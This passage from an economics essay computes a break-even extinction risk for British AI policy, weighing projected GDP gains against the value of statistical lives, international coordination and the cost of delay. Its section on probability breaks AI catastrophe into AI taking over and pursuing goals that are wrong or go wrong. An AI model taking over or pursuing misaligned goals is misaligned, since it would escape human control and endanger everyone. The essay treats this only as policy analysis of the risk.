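At £2.2 million each, the lives of 69 million people are worth about £152 trillion. The break-even risk is the gain divided by that loss:

£2.6 trillion ÷ £152 trillion = 1.7 percent

If pursuing the gains adds less than 1.7 percentage points to the chance that everyone in Britain dies during the decade, the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm. At that threshold, one person gains about £37,500 over ten years and takes on an extra 1.7 percentage point chance of dying. For a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the population, the break-even risk would be ten times as high, at 17 percentage points.

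The result depends a great deal on which gains we count.

| Gains counted | Total | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, no discounting | £2.6 trillion | 1.7% |
| Ten years, discounted at 3.5% a year | £2.0 trillion | 1.3% |
| Permanent, discounted at 3.5% a year | £11.6 trillion | 7.6% |
| Ten years, using the IMF's lower estimate from 2026 | £1.3 trillion | 0.9% |
| Ten years, if policy secures half of the gains | £1.3 trillion | 0.9% |
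| Ten years, if policy secures a tenth of the gains | £0.26 trillion | 0.2% |

Permanent gains raise the break-even risk nearly sixfold compared with ten years of discounted gains. But the calculation then counts money for people who haven't been born yet without counting the loss of their lives. If the population stays constant and the average person alive today has 40 years left, including those future lives lowers the break-even risk from 7.6 percent to about 5.7 percent.

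The last two rows are closer to the choice ministers face. British firms would adopt a good deal of AI without any government plan, and most everyday uses add almost nothing to the risk of extinction. An assessment of a policy should therefore count only the growth and risk it adds. If faster planning approval and public computing power secure a tenth of the gains, they justify at most 0.17 percentage points of added risk.

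All these rows pair the gain from one kind of AI with the risk from another. The £47 billion comes from a model in which AI works much like earlier automation, while AI that could kill everyone would be far more powerful and would probably bring larger gains if it went well. Jones said of his own models that the worlds with the most growth are also the ones most likely to be dangerous. Someone who expects AI that powerful should use a larger gain as well as a larger risk.

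Economists can use the same value of life to help judge safety spending. The £500 million in the 2026 Budget would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone in Britain dying by about one in 300,000.

### Can we put a price on extinction?

One objection is that the official value is for small risks, such as those a safer road junction removes. Multiplying it by the whole population gives £152 trillion, roughly 50 times Britain's yearly GDP and more than anyone could pay. Francis quotes the transport department's warning that its estimates "do not represent actual costs".

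The question in the break-even calculation, though, is whether £37,500 is enough to compensate a person for a 1.7 percent risk of death, and nobody has to pay £152 trillion. That risk is still much larger than the risks in road appraisal, and people usually want more money for each unit of risk as the risk grows, so 1.7 percent is more likely to be too high than too low. Using the American value of $10 million, roughly £7.5 million, would reduce it to 0.5 percent.

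Others object to the whole method. Ruan (2026) argued in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that consumption, utility and survival leave out much of what makes a life good, and that past certain thresholds no gain elsewhere can make up for a loss. Extinction is the clearest candidate for such a loss, because it would end every family, language and unfinished project as well as every life. Growiec and Prettner made the related point that humanity can recover from individual deaths by having children, but not from losing everyone at once.

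I think this is a good reason to treat the break-even risk as a ceiling, but a weaker reason to refuse the calculation, because a rule against any added risk of extinction would prohibit a lot of ordinary medical and scientific research. The threshold view also gives governments little help in deciding how much to spend on safety.

### Nobody agrees on the probability

Growiec and Prettner collected estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that run from under 0.01 percent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95 percent, from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They broke the probability into four parts: that AI able to replace all human work arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that its goals go wrong later if they were right at first. Setting every part at 50 percent gives:

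(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 19 percent

The arithmetic is simple, but nobody has good evidence for the four inputs. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026), a review of research on AI's effects, found that 86 percent of the studies on existential risk were conceptual. Such studies can show how a catastrophe might happen, but they provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

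A break-even figure is useful because it is easier to judge whether the added risk is above or below 1.7 percent than to estimate its exact probability. People whose risk estimates are very low or very high can make that judgment. For those in between, the answer can depend on how much of the gains they assume a policy secures. Growiec and Prettner list an estimate of 0.38 percent from "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. That is well below the break-even risk for a policy that secures all of the gains, but more than twice the break-even risk for one that secures a tenth of them. The comparison is rough, because such estimates cover the total risk over several decades, while a government needs to know how much risk its own policy adds.

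### What one country can control

Britain controls only a small part of a global risk. If it holds back and an American or Chinese company builds the same system a few months later, Britain loses the gains and its people face almost the same danger. Growiec and Prettner compared this to a race in which no country can safely slow down unless its rivals do.

But British policy also affects people elsewhere. If the lives of the world's 8.2 billion people count equally, each at £2.2 million, Britain's ten-year gain justifies raising the chance that everyone dies by at most about one in 7,000. A government that counts only British lives can reasonably accept about 119 times as much risk, and every other government can reason the same way about its own people. If countries decide together, they can count everyone's gains as well as everyone's lives. If the gain per person were the same everywhere,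 their combined limit would again be 1.7 percent. This makes international agreement more valuable than any one country's restraint.

### What a delay costs

On the government's figures, a one-year delay lowers output by £47 billion a year for ten years, or £470 billion in total. That loss is equivalent to 0.31 percentage points of extinction risk. It is the same whether or not the gains from AI are permanent, because the delayed economy catches up in the eleventh year. Giving up AI altogether would cost far more, so that cost is a poor estimate of the cost of a delay.

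Delay can also lead to more deaths. If AI were about to halve the British death rate, as in Jones's hopeful case, a one-year delay would mean about 345,000 extra deaths, and the delay would have to cut extinction risk by more than 0.5 percentage points to make up for them. If AI were about to prevent 1 percent of deaths, which is easier to imagine in the next few years, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than 0.01 points.

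Rules can also slow progress before they take effect. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability law would be extended. A government considering a pause would have to account for research that companies abandon because they don't know what will come next.

Acemoglu and Lensman reply that a short delay does little harm compared with an irreversible disaster. Jones also wrote that it may be best to wait as long as safety work is still lowering the risk. A commentary on his first paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added the option of a pause to the model, and after a correction to its code in August 2025, some pause was the best choice in certain cases. The benefit comes mainly from using the time to make AI safer, since a year without safety progress still costs £470 billion and mostly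 just postpones the danger.
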